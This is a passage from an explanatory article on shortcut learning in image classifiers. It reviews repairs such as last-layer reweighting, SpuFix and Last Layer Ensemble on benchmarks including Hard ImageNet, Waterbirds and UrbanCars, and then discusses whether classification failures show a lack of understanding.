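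Reliance on texture was harder to change. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50 on repainted ImageNet photographs raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. This gain was about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on them.

A network can also compute a useful feature and lose it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. So when last-layer retraining fails, the network may still have detected the object in an earlier layer.

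### Small gains on Hard ImageNet

Building a balanced set requires knowing which pictures contain the cue. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri and colleagues used their ranking of ImageNet photographs instead of new labels, and fine-tuned the last layer on only the photographs with weak spurious cues. They report that this closes the accuracy gap between photographs with strong and weak cues, with little loss of overall accuracy. Because the same ranking selected the photographs and defined the gap, the result covers only cues that the ranking detects.

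Moayeri and colleagues tried two repairs on Hard ImageNet, both of which changed only the network's last layer. Deep feature reweighting retrained that layer on the 100 photographs with the strongest spurious cues and the 100 with the weakest from each class. Core risk minimisation added noise to the pixels outside the object in about half of the training pictures and penalised the network when small changes to those pixels would strongly affect its loss.

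The table gives accuracy in percent on intact photographs and on copies in which a neighbouring piece of the picture covers the object. The last column shows relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) with moderate noise. RFS is higher when the network depends more on the object.

| Network and repair | Intact | Object covered | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, none | 96.79 | 81.15 | −0.19 |
| DeiT, core risk minimisation | 96.39 | 80.75 | 0.02 |
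| DeiT, reweighting | 96.66 | 77.94 | −0.20 |
| DeiT, both | 96.52 | 77.81 | −0.10 |
| ResNet-50, none | 94.25 | 67.38 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-50, core risk minimisation | 92.91 | 68.32 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, reweighting | 94.39 | 66.71 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-50, both | 91.31 | 63.90 | −0.23 |

With both repairs, ResNet-50 identified the covered object 3.5 points less often, but its accuracy on intact photographs also fell by 2.9 points. The share of its accuracy that it kept without the object barely improved, from 71% to 70%. Its RFS got worse, although the paper describes the repairs as improving every measure. DeiT did better, losing 3.3 points on the covered photographs and almost nothing on the intact ones.

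These small gains don't show that the networks have no features for the objects. With only 15 possible answers, the surroundings are often still enough to identify the right one. This comparison doesn't include photographs of the objects without their usual surroundings, which would test the repair better.

### When a repair fails for lack of data

Delzer and Bender (2026) show in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a repair can depend heavily on the pictures available for it. They compared five methods on small datasets with two classes. In most of the datasets, each group that broke the usual pattern had only eight training pictures.

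In one task, a ResNet-18 had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the training pictures. Its accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of square and background, was 51.1%. Deep feature reweighting raised this only to 52.1%, but counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) raised it to 94.5%.

CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If only the cue has changed, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label.

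Reweighting probably did poorly here because it used just 32 pictures, all of which the network had already learned to classify correctly, so there was little left to correct. On pictures of ovarian follicles, with 93 examples per group, it raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. Delzer and Bender suggest that reweighting did poorly partly because it changes only the last layer. That is less likely, because they say they also fine-tuned only the last layer for CFKD, starting from the same network, so the features reaching that layer must have been good enough to separate the squares.

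CFKD did best in six of the nine tests, though it used a teacher network trained on unbiased data in place of a human expert. Bender also helped to develop the method. CFKD made no difference to average accuracy on one version of a hospital dataset.

The other four methods require labels showing which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels by grouping similar heatmaps, but got no usable ones for four of the nine datasets. On a fifth, only 20% of the pictures assigned to one rare group belonged there. Choosing settings was also unreliable because most of the validation sets had only two pictures from each rare group.

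### Deleting a known cue from the logit

SpuFix, which Neuhaus and colleagues developed alongside Spurious ImageNet, needs no retraining. Their search had already split each logit into components and identified some as spurious. SpuFix subtracts a spurious component whenever it raises the logit:

fₖ(x) after SpuFix = fₖ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum runs over the spurious components of class k, and αₗ(x) is the amount that component l adds compared with an average photograph of the class.

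In the earlier example with three features, the average terms were 6 for the beak, 1 for red plastic and 1 for glass. An empty feeder with terms of 0, 4 and 4 has a logit of 8, higher than the 6 of a hummingbird with no feeder. The feeder's red plastic and glass terms are each 3 above average, and SpuFix subtracts this excess. The empty feeder's logit falls to 2, and the hummingbird's stays at 6.

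To apply the fix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with αₗ across the class's training photographs. They then remove that direction's positive contribution. The table shows the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
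| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 |
| Maryland group's adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | −0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.0 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21k first | 0.917 | 0.925 | −0.1 |

The test favours the first network, because Neuhaus and colleagues found the test photographs by looking for high values of the same components that SpuFix removes. But the Maryland network, which they did not use to choose photographs, improved almost as much.

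Stronger models had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. SpuFix removed 36% of the first network's shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 21% for VOLO-D5, 8% for ConvNeXt-L and 6% for the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1k. A single matched direction probably captures only part of how these networks represent a cue.

### Changing more than the last layer

Singla and colleagues trained entire ResNet-50 networks with core risk minimisation on nearly all of ImageNet. Accuracy on images with noise added outside the core regions rose by 11.84%, and accuracy on clean photographs rose slightly. However, the training used the same kind of noise as the test, so the networks may have learned to tolerate noisy backgrounds without relying less on ordinary ones.

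*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added an artificial pattern to ImageNet pictures so that networks would rely on it. Ordinary fine-tuning helped only slightly and widened the accuracy gap between pictures with and without the pattern. Targeted edits to the model, made using a small set of cleaned pictures, nearly closed the gap. An added pattern is probably easier to isolate than a natural cue such as snow.

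Other methods change how the network is trained. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that larger training steps reduce the use of backgrounds and textures, including in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet evidence comes from heatmaps, a less direct measure than accuracy on pictures without those cues.

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues altered pictures until a network gave a wrong answer, then trained a second network on the altered pictures with those wrong answers as labels. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 76.1% and lowered overall accuracy by one point. The title overstates the result, since the second network still misclassified nearly a quarter of the worst group's pictures.

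### Reducing one shortcut can expose another

Most of these experiments involve one known cue, but a real photograph usually contains several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens with two. Each picture shows a car in the centre, another object to its right, and a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of pictures, and so does the other object (such as a fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country). Both match in 90.25% of pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%.

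Li and colleagues report how far accuracy drops when a cue is unusual. The table shows their figures converted to accuracies, in percent. The first column is an average over the groups, weighted by how common each was in training. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

| Training method | Training proportions | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
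|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Reweighting, background labels | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Reweighting, object labels | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Reweighting, both labels | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

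Training with Group DRO using only background labels raised accuracy on images with an unusual background by 9.5 points, but lowered accuracy on images with an unusual object by 17.3 points. Using only object labels had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut makes models rely more on the other.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that accuracy can fall in this way even if reliance on the other cue stays the same. In Alavi's simplified linear model, a cue that matches the label in a share ρ of the training pictures has a strength of

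s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The network adds the strengths of the cues that favour the correct class, subtracts the strengths of those that favour the wrong one, and classifies the image correctly if the total is positive.

Suppose the car's shape identifies its type 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.2. The background and the other object are each 95% reliable, which gives each a strength of 2.9. For a city car on a city street next to a cow, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, so the network classifies the car correctly. If a repair removes the influence of the background, the total becomes 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the network misclassifies the car because the street no longer offsets the cow's unchanged influence.

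Alavi also proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as a repair covers more cues. The UrbanCars results fit this, since every repair in the table raised accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual. Real repairs may still increase reliance on the remaining cue, but these accuracies can't be used to distinguish that effect from the loss of a cue that had been offsetting it.

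The evidence from ImageNet itself is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on pictures altered to target one cue at a time. Training on repainted pictures reduced reliance on texture but increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three out of 50 carton photographs. It also increased the background gap from 5.19 to 5.66 points, a difference of about 19 out of 4,050 test pictures.

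Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture. Another layer estimates which kind a new picture resembles and weights the other layers' outputs accordingly. On ImageNet, the method reduced the watermark's effect on cartons to 10 points and the background gap to 3.82, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.39% to 76.25%. The researchers had to know the cues in advance, and they trained with the same kinds of alteration that the tests use.

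Alavi's method covers cues one at a time, starting with the strongest. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when the edits were exact. When an image editor made the changes, the method did worse than with exact edits but still improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks.

Faulty edits are a particular risk because they may change the object while the label stays the same. In a simulation with otherwise perfectly consistent data, one such example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights made training more tolerant of such errors.

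### When removing context costs accuracy

A repair lowers overall accuracy if the cue is usually right and the object is hard to recognise without it. On Waterbirds, reweighting improved accuracy on the worst group by 18 points but reduced overall accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, which Kirichenko and colleagues calculated by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Only 5% of the training pictures have a mismatched background. If accuracy rose by 18 points on all of these, it fell by about 5 points on the other 95%. Reweighting would then raise overall accuracy only where more than about 22% of pictures have a mismatched background.

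On ImageNet-9, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on a mixture of original pictures and pictures with random backgrounds, which kept the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs small. They attribute the remaining drop to the real information that backgrounds contain about the class.

Some of the accuracy lost with SpuFix was on images that the model had classified correctly without recognizing the object. Neuhaus and colleagues traced several of the new errors to classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the standard crop often leaves the object out of the image.

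## Do these failures show that classifiers lack understanding?

The retraining experiments showed that a network can compute an object's features and still give the wrong answer because something else in the picture outweighs them. Whether such a network understands what a dog sled is depends on what "understand" means. In 2018 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues held a workshop on this question. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reports that the participants listed signs of understanding, such as causal models and the ability to generalise, instead of proposing a definition. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had called such terms "suitcase words" because people pack so many meanings into them.

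### Four meanings of "understanding a dog sled"

| Meaning | What it requires | Can an image classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ordinary examples | Naming most photographs of dog sleds correctly | Yes |
| Using the right evidence | Answering "dogsled" because of the sled | Yes, in principle |
| Staying correct when accompaniments change | Recognising a sled behind schnauzers or in a shed | Yes, in principle |
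| Knowing what it is for and how its parts work | Knowing that the dogs pull, the harness transmits the pull and the runners slide | It has no way to show this |

The second and third meanings need separate tests. A network that recognises the harness instead of the sled would give the same output when the breed changes, even though it uses the wrong evidence. A network that detects the sled may still output "standard schnauzer" when schnauzers are pulling it.

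A classifier cannot demonstrate understanding in the fourth sense because it outputs only a list of probabilities for its classes. Nobody can ask it whether the sled would move if the harness broke. Its features might contain relevant information, such as which way the dogs are facing, but training favours such features only if they help to predict the label. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, make a similar point about face-recognition software, which identifies faces without understanding that they are parts of bodies.

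One participant in Mitchell's workshop suggested testing whether a machine understands "jump" by checking whether it can jump when told to, point out who is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and avoid hitting the ceiling. An image classifier could attempt only the second task. Multimodal language models can at least answer questions about harnesses and runners, so the fourth meaning of "understanding" is a more reasonable standard for them.

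### The argument from failure

Mitchell (2019) argues that networks' lack of robustness underscores their lack of humanlike understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer likewise call unpredictable errors and poor generalisation key indicators that a system lacks understanding. Applied to the dog sled, the argument could run as follows:

1. The classifier's answer changes when the dogs change, or stays the same when the sled is removed.
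2. A classifier that behaves in this way recognises the dogs and the snow, not the sled.
3. A system that cannot recognise a dog sled does not understand what one is.
4. Therefore, the classifier does not understand what a dog sled is.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is true of some pictures, but ResNet-50 kept "dogsled" as its top answer after several changes to the dogs' breed.

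The second premise is much weaker. A change in the prediction when the dogs' breed changes shows that breed matters, but the network may still be using the sled. If the prediction stays the same after the sled is removed, the surroundings are enough to produce it, though the sled may still add evidence when it is present. A single network can behave in both ways even if the sled is its best evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sled adds 6 to the "dogsled" logit and a team of huskies on snow adds 5.

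| Picture | "Dogsled" logit | Highest other logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies pulling a sled | 11 | 4 | dogsled |
| Huskies, sled removed | 5 | 4 | dogsled |
| Schnauzers pulling a sled | 6 | 12 | schnauzer |
| Empty sled | 6 | 3 | dogsled |

In the third picture, "dogsled" has a probability of at most 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. ResNet-50 likewise gave "dogsled" less than 0.3% in the real schnauzer example. A network can therefore detect the sled well and still give "dogsled" such a low probability. More direct tests would be to show the network an empty sled on a plain background, or to compare the "dogsled" logit for the same scene with and without the sled.

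The third premise is false under the fourth meaning of understanding, because someone blind from birth can know what a dog sled is for and how it works without recognising one in a photograph. Recognising a dog sled is not enough for understanding it either. Mitchell asks what separates representing something, as a thermostat represents temperature, from understanding it.

A more careful version of the argument avoids most of these problems: a system with a humanlike concept of a dog sled would recognise a clearly visible one whatever breed was pulling it, and ResNet-50 sometimes doesn't. This version concerns only the third meaning. The schnauzer picture is poor evidence even for this, because "schnauzer" is also a correct answer. The labradoodle picture is better evidence, since ResNet-50's answer was wrong. But people also make more mistakes when an object is in the wrong scene, so occasional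 errors of this kind aren't enough to rule out understanding.

### Shortcuts and intended solutions

In their paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe such failures as a mismatch between the shortcut a network learned and the solution people intended. Both work on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, but only the intended solution also works on pictures that differ systematically from them. Networks also label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, which shows that they have generalised from their training photographs, but not in the way people intended.

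Animals can mislead researchers in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtly different colours, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

To avoid such mistakes, the paper adapts Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. In the adapted version, nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. High accuracy on ordinary dog-sled photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network has a concept of a sled, because a network that relied on huskies and snow could also get most of them right.

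The rule is a default assumption for ambiguous evidence. It can't show that an ability is absent, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks can acquire high-level abilities. It also doesn't apply when a shortcut fails to explain the results. For example, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on birds with matching backgrounds still recognised almost all birds of both types against plain grey, which it could not have done using backgrounds alone.

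### Which part of the picture did the label mean?

Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In their toy problem, nothing in the training data specifies that the network should classify by shape instead of position. A defender of the dog-sled classifier can similarly argue that each label applied to a whole photograph, without specifying that "dogsled" meant the frame on runners and not the dogs, the snow or the whole outing.

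The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem. He invented the word "grue", which, roughly, describes things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Similarly, if every training photograph showed huskies, they would fit "sled pulled by huskies" as well as "sled pulled by dogs".

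W. V. Quine, another philosopher, suggested that people favour concepts such as "green" because evolution has shaped which similarities they notice. Children also see people point at sleds, pull them and ride on them. An ImageNet classifier has none of these advantages, so it seems unfair to conclude that it is incapable of understanding just because it learned a different rule that fits the same pictures.

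This is a good defence of networks in general but a weaker one of this network, because some of ImageNet's dog sleds presumably lack huskies, and those photographs count against the narrower concept. More importantly, even if the training data are to blame for the network not learning a concept, the network still hasn't learned it.

The defence is stronger if the task is to predict the official label, because huskies help predict it. The network then fails only at finding sleds, which is a different task that people gave it afterwards.

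### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare people with networks. For example, infants look longer at an object that floats without support, so they know that objects fall, but they still drop their toys because their motor control is poor.

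Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar. His failure to learn the grammar is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak is.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. The second is the most relevant to the dog sled example. A classifier can't answer "schnauzers pulling a sled" because its top answer is one label from a fixed list. Firestone points out that one person might describe Michelangelo's *David* as "man" and another as "marble" without seeing it very differently. It would be fairer to ask people to choose a single ImageNet label for the schnauzer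 picture, or to train a separate output to report whether a sled is present.

Zhou and Firestone had tried the first of these approaches with noise-like images that networks confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose from a few ImageNet labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed these results, added new experiments and found much less agreement. The images may therefore be a poor example, but the limited choice of labels is still a real constraint.

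Firestone's example of a deeper failure is the inability of networks to judge whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on this task using simple drawings, and all performed at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The networks had only two possible answers, so a restrictive list of labels can't explain the result. But in 2021, Messina and colleagues reported that newer convolutional networks could learn such tasks, so even a failure in a fair test may apply only to some network designs.

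#### Is the last layer part of what a network knows?

Firestone's distinction suggests a favourable reading of the retraining experiments. On this reading, a network that recognises an object after researchers replace its last layer already had the competence, but the old layer hid it, much as poor motor control can hide what an infant knows.

The comparison is imperfect because an infant's hands are separate from its knowledge of gravity, whereas the last layer stores the weights that determine what counts as evidence for "dogsled". If the network has anything like a concept of a dog sled, these weights are part of it. Retraining also provides new examples that teach the network which features matter. The experiments therefore show that the earlier layers had the information needed for a better concept, but not that the original classifier already had one.

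#### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured performance and competence separately in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows how a few coloured grids change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked three multimodal language models for the finished grid and the rule behind it, then judged whether the rule used the intended idea.

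In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size and then by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when they were in text form, while people, who saw them as images, solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The 7% figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that came with people's correct answers. People might also have used more unintended rules if they had seen numbers instead of colours.

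The result was reversed when the models were given the puzzles as images. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, so accuracy underestimated its grasp of the ideas in this format after overestimating it in the other.

Newer models have replaced the three that Beger and colleagues tested, and abstract puzzles differ greatly from photographs. But the study clearly illustrates both errors to avoid in the dog-sled argument: treating a right answer as proof that a model has the right concept, and treating a wrong answer as proof that the concept is missing. An ordinary classifier can't state its rule, so researchers have to infer it from how the classifier's answers change when they alter the pictures.

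### Does understanding require humanlike vision?

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) addresses the narrower question of whether networks recognise objects the way people do. Many researchers had called networks the best models of human vision because they predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models. Bowers and colleagues object that good predictions don't show that two systems work alike. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though their mechanisms have little in common.

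They support this with an experiment in which networks learned to classify photographs by small patches of pixels that the researchers had added. The researchers then measured how far the pictures that the networks represented as similar also produced similar activity in a macaque's visual cortex. For some patch positions, the match was as good as for networks trained on ordinary photographs. A network can therefore resemble a brain on this measure while relying on a cue that animals don't use.

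Bowers and colleagues conclude that researchers should test networks with controlled experiments that change one property of a picture at a time. The edits to the sled dog pictures are an imperfect attempt at such an experiment.

In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, one of the replies published alongside the paper, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept many of the differences but call them a "snapshot in time". They note that some newer networks favour shape much as people do, and that researchers had usually trained vision networks only to recognise static images. They see no convincing evidence that networks must fail in principle.

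Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. They recommend different training data and learning algorithms. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but give networks tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology because they can represent so much.

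Much of this dispute is about how to build better models of people, which bears on understanding only if understanding has to be humanlike. A network could reliably recognise sleds in any setting by a method that no person uses. It would then satisfy the third meaning of "understanding", even though it would be a poor model of human vision. The dog-sled failures matter because the answers are wrong, whether or not the method is unusual.

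Comparisons with people can also set too high a standard by overestimating human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against this mistake, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". People sometimes misidentify clearly visible objects, so a network shouldn't have to identify them correctly every time.

### Can a feature be real if people don't use it?

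Some patterns that networks use are invisible to people but still carry information. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labeled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "cat". They trained a second network on these pictures alone, and it classified ordinary photographs correctly. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

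One critic replied that the second network had simply learned what the first one had learned. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but argued that these subtle patterns were all it could have learned from the first network. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that such patterns are useful but easy to subvert, and reveal "a fundamental misalignment" between people and models.

A predictive pattern may also be an artefact, which is neither random noise nor a property of the object. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. A listener could mistake the drop for a change in the horn, but anyone who knows the cause can use it to calculate the train's speed.

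Cues in ImageNet can likewise be real and useful for predicting labels without being part of the concept. Huskies are associated with the label "dogsled", but they are better evidence for the label than for the presence of a sled. The watermark on the carton photographs is a clearer example, because it indicates where the photographs came from but is unrelated to what makes an object a carton.

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it will still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if large models use enough of them to match human abilities. They suggest that this might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, and give AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible example. The argument is strong when applied to systems that remain accurate in new conditions. It doesn't apply to a classifier that labels an empty feeder "hummingbird", because that label is wrong regardless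 of how the network produced it.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

On one view, higher accuracy doesn't bring a classifier any closer to understanding, because understanding requires a kind of knowledge that a system either has or lacks. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human concepts as mental models that include causes, which let people predict what would happen if something changed, explain their answers and deal with situations they have never seen. Someone who knows that dogs pull a sled can work out, without seeing an example, that schnauzers could pull one too. A classifier trained on a million more photographs might handle schnauzers correctly but still lack the knowledge that anything was being pulled.

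The best argument for this view is that it explains why fixing one failure often leaves others. If a network has learned only which things tend to appear together, each unfamiliar combination is a new problem. But on this view, an ordinary classifier would lack understanding even if it never made a mistake, so the dog-sled errors can't be the reason it lacks understanding.

The alternative is to treat understanding as a matter of degree. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that defines understanding relative to a choice of questions, answers and explanations. For dog sleds, one set of questions might be about ordinary photographs, another about photographs of sleds with unusual dogs or backgrounds, and a third about what would happen if the harness broke. ResNet-50 could do well on the first set and less well on the second, but it couldn't answer the third at all.

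This fits how people talk about one another's understanding. A child who has seen sleds in a picture book, a tourist who has ridden on one and a musher who builds them all understand dog sleds to some extent, and no obvious line separates those who understand from those who don't. It also fits the experiments, in which classifiers usually lose only some of their accuracy when an object's surroundings change.

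The weakness of the graded view is that whoever chooses the questions can largely determine the result. ResNet-50 looks competent when tested on ordinary photographs and hopeless when tested only on its known failures. The all-or-nothing view has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which kind of knowledge is essential. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this choice also affects verdicts on language models, which may lack understanding if understanding requires a satisfactory internal model of the world. For image classifiers, the graded view has the practical advantage that critics must specify what the network can't do, which an experiment can then check.
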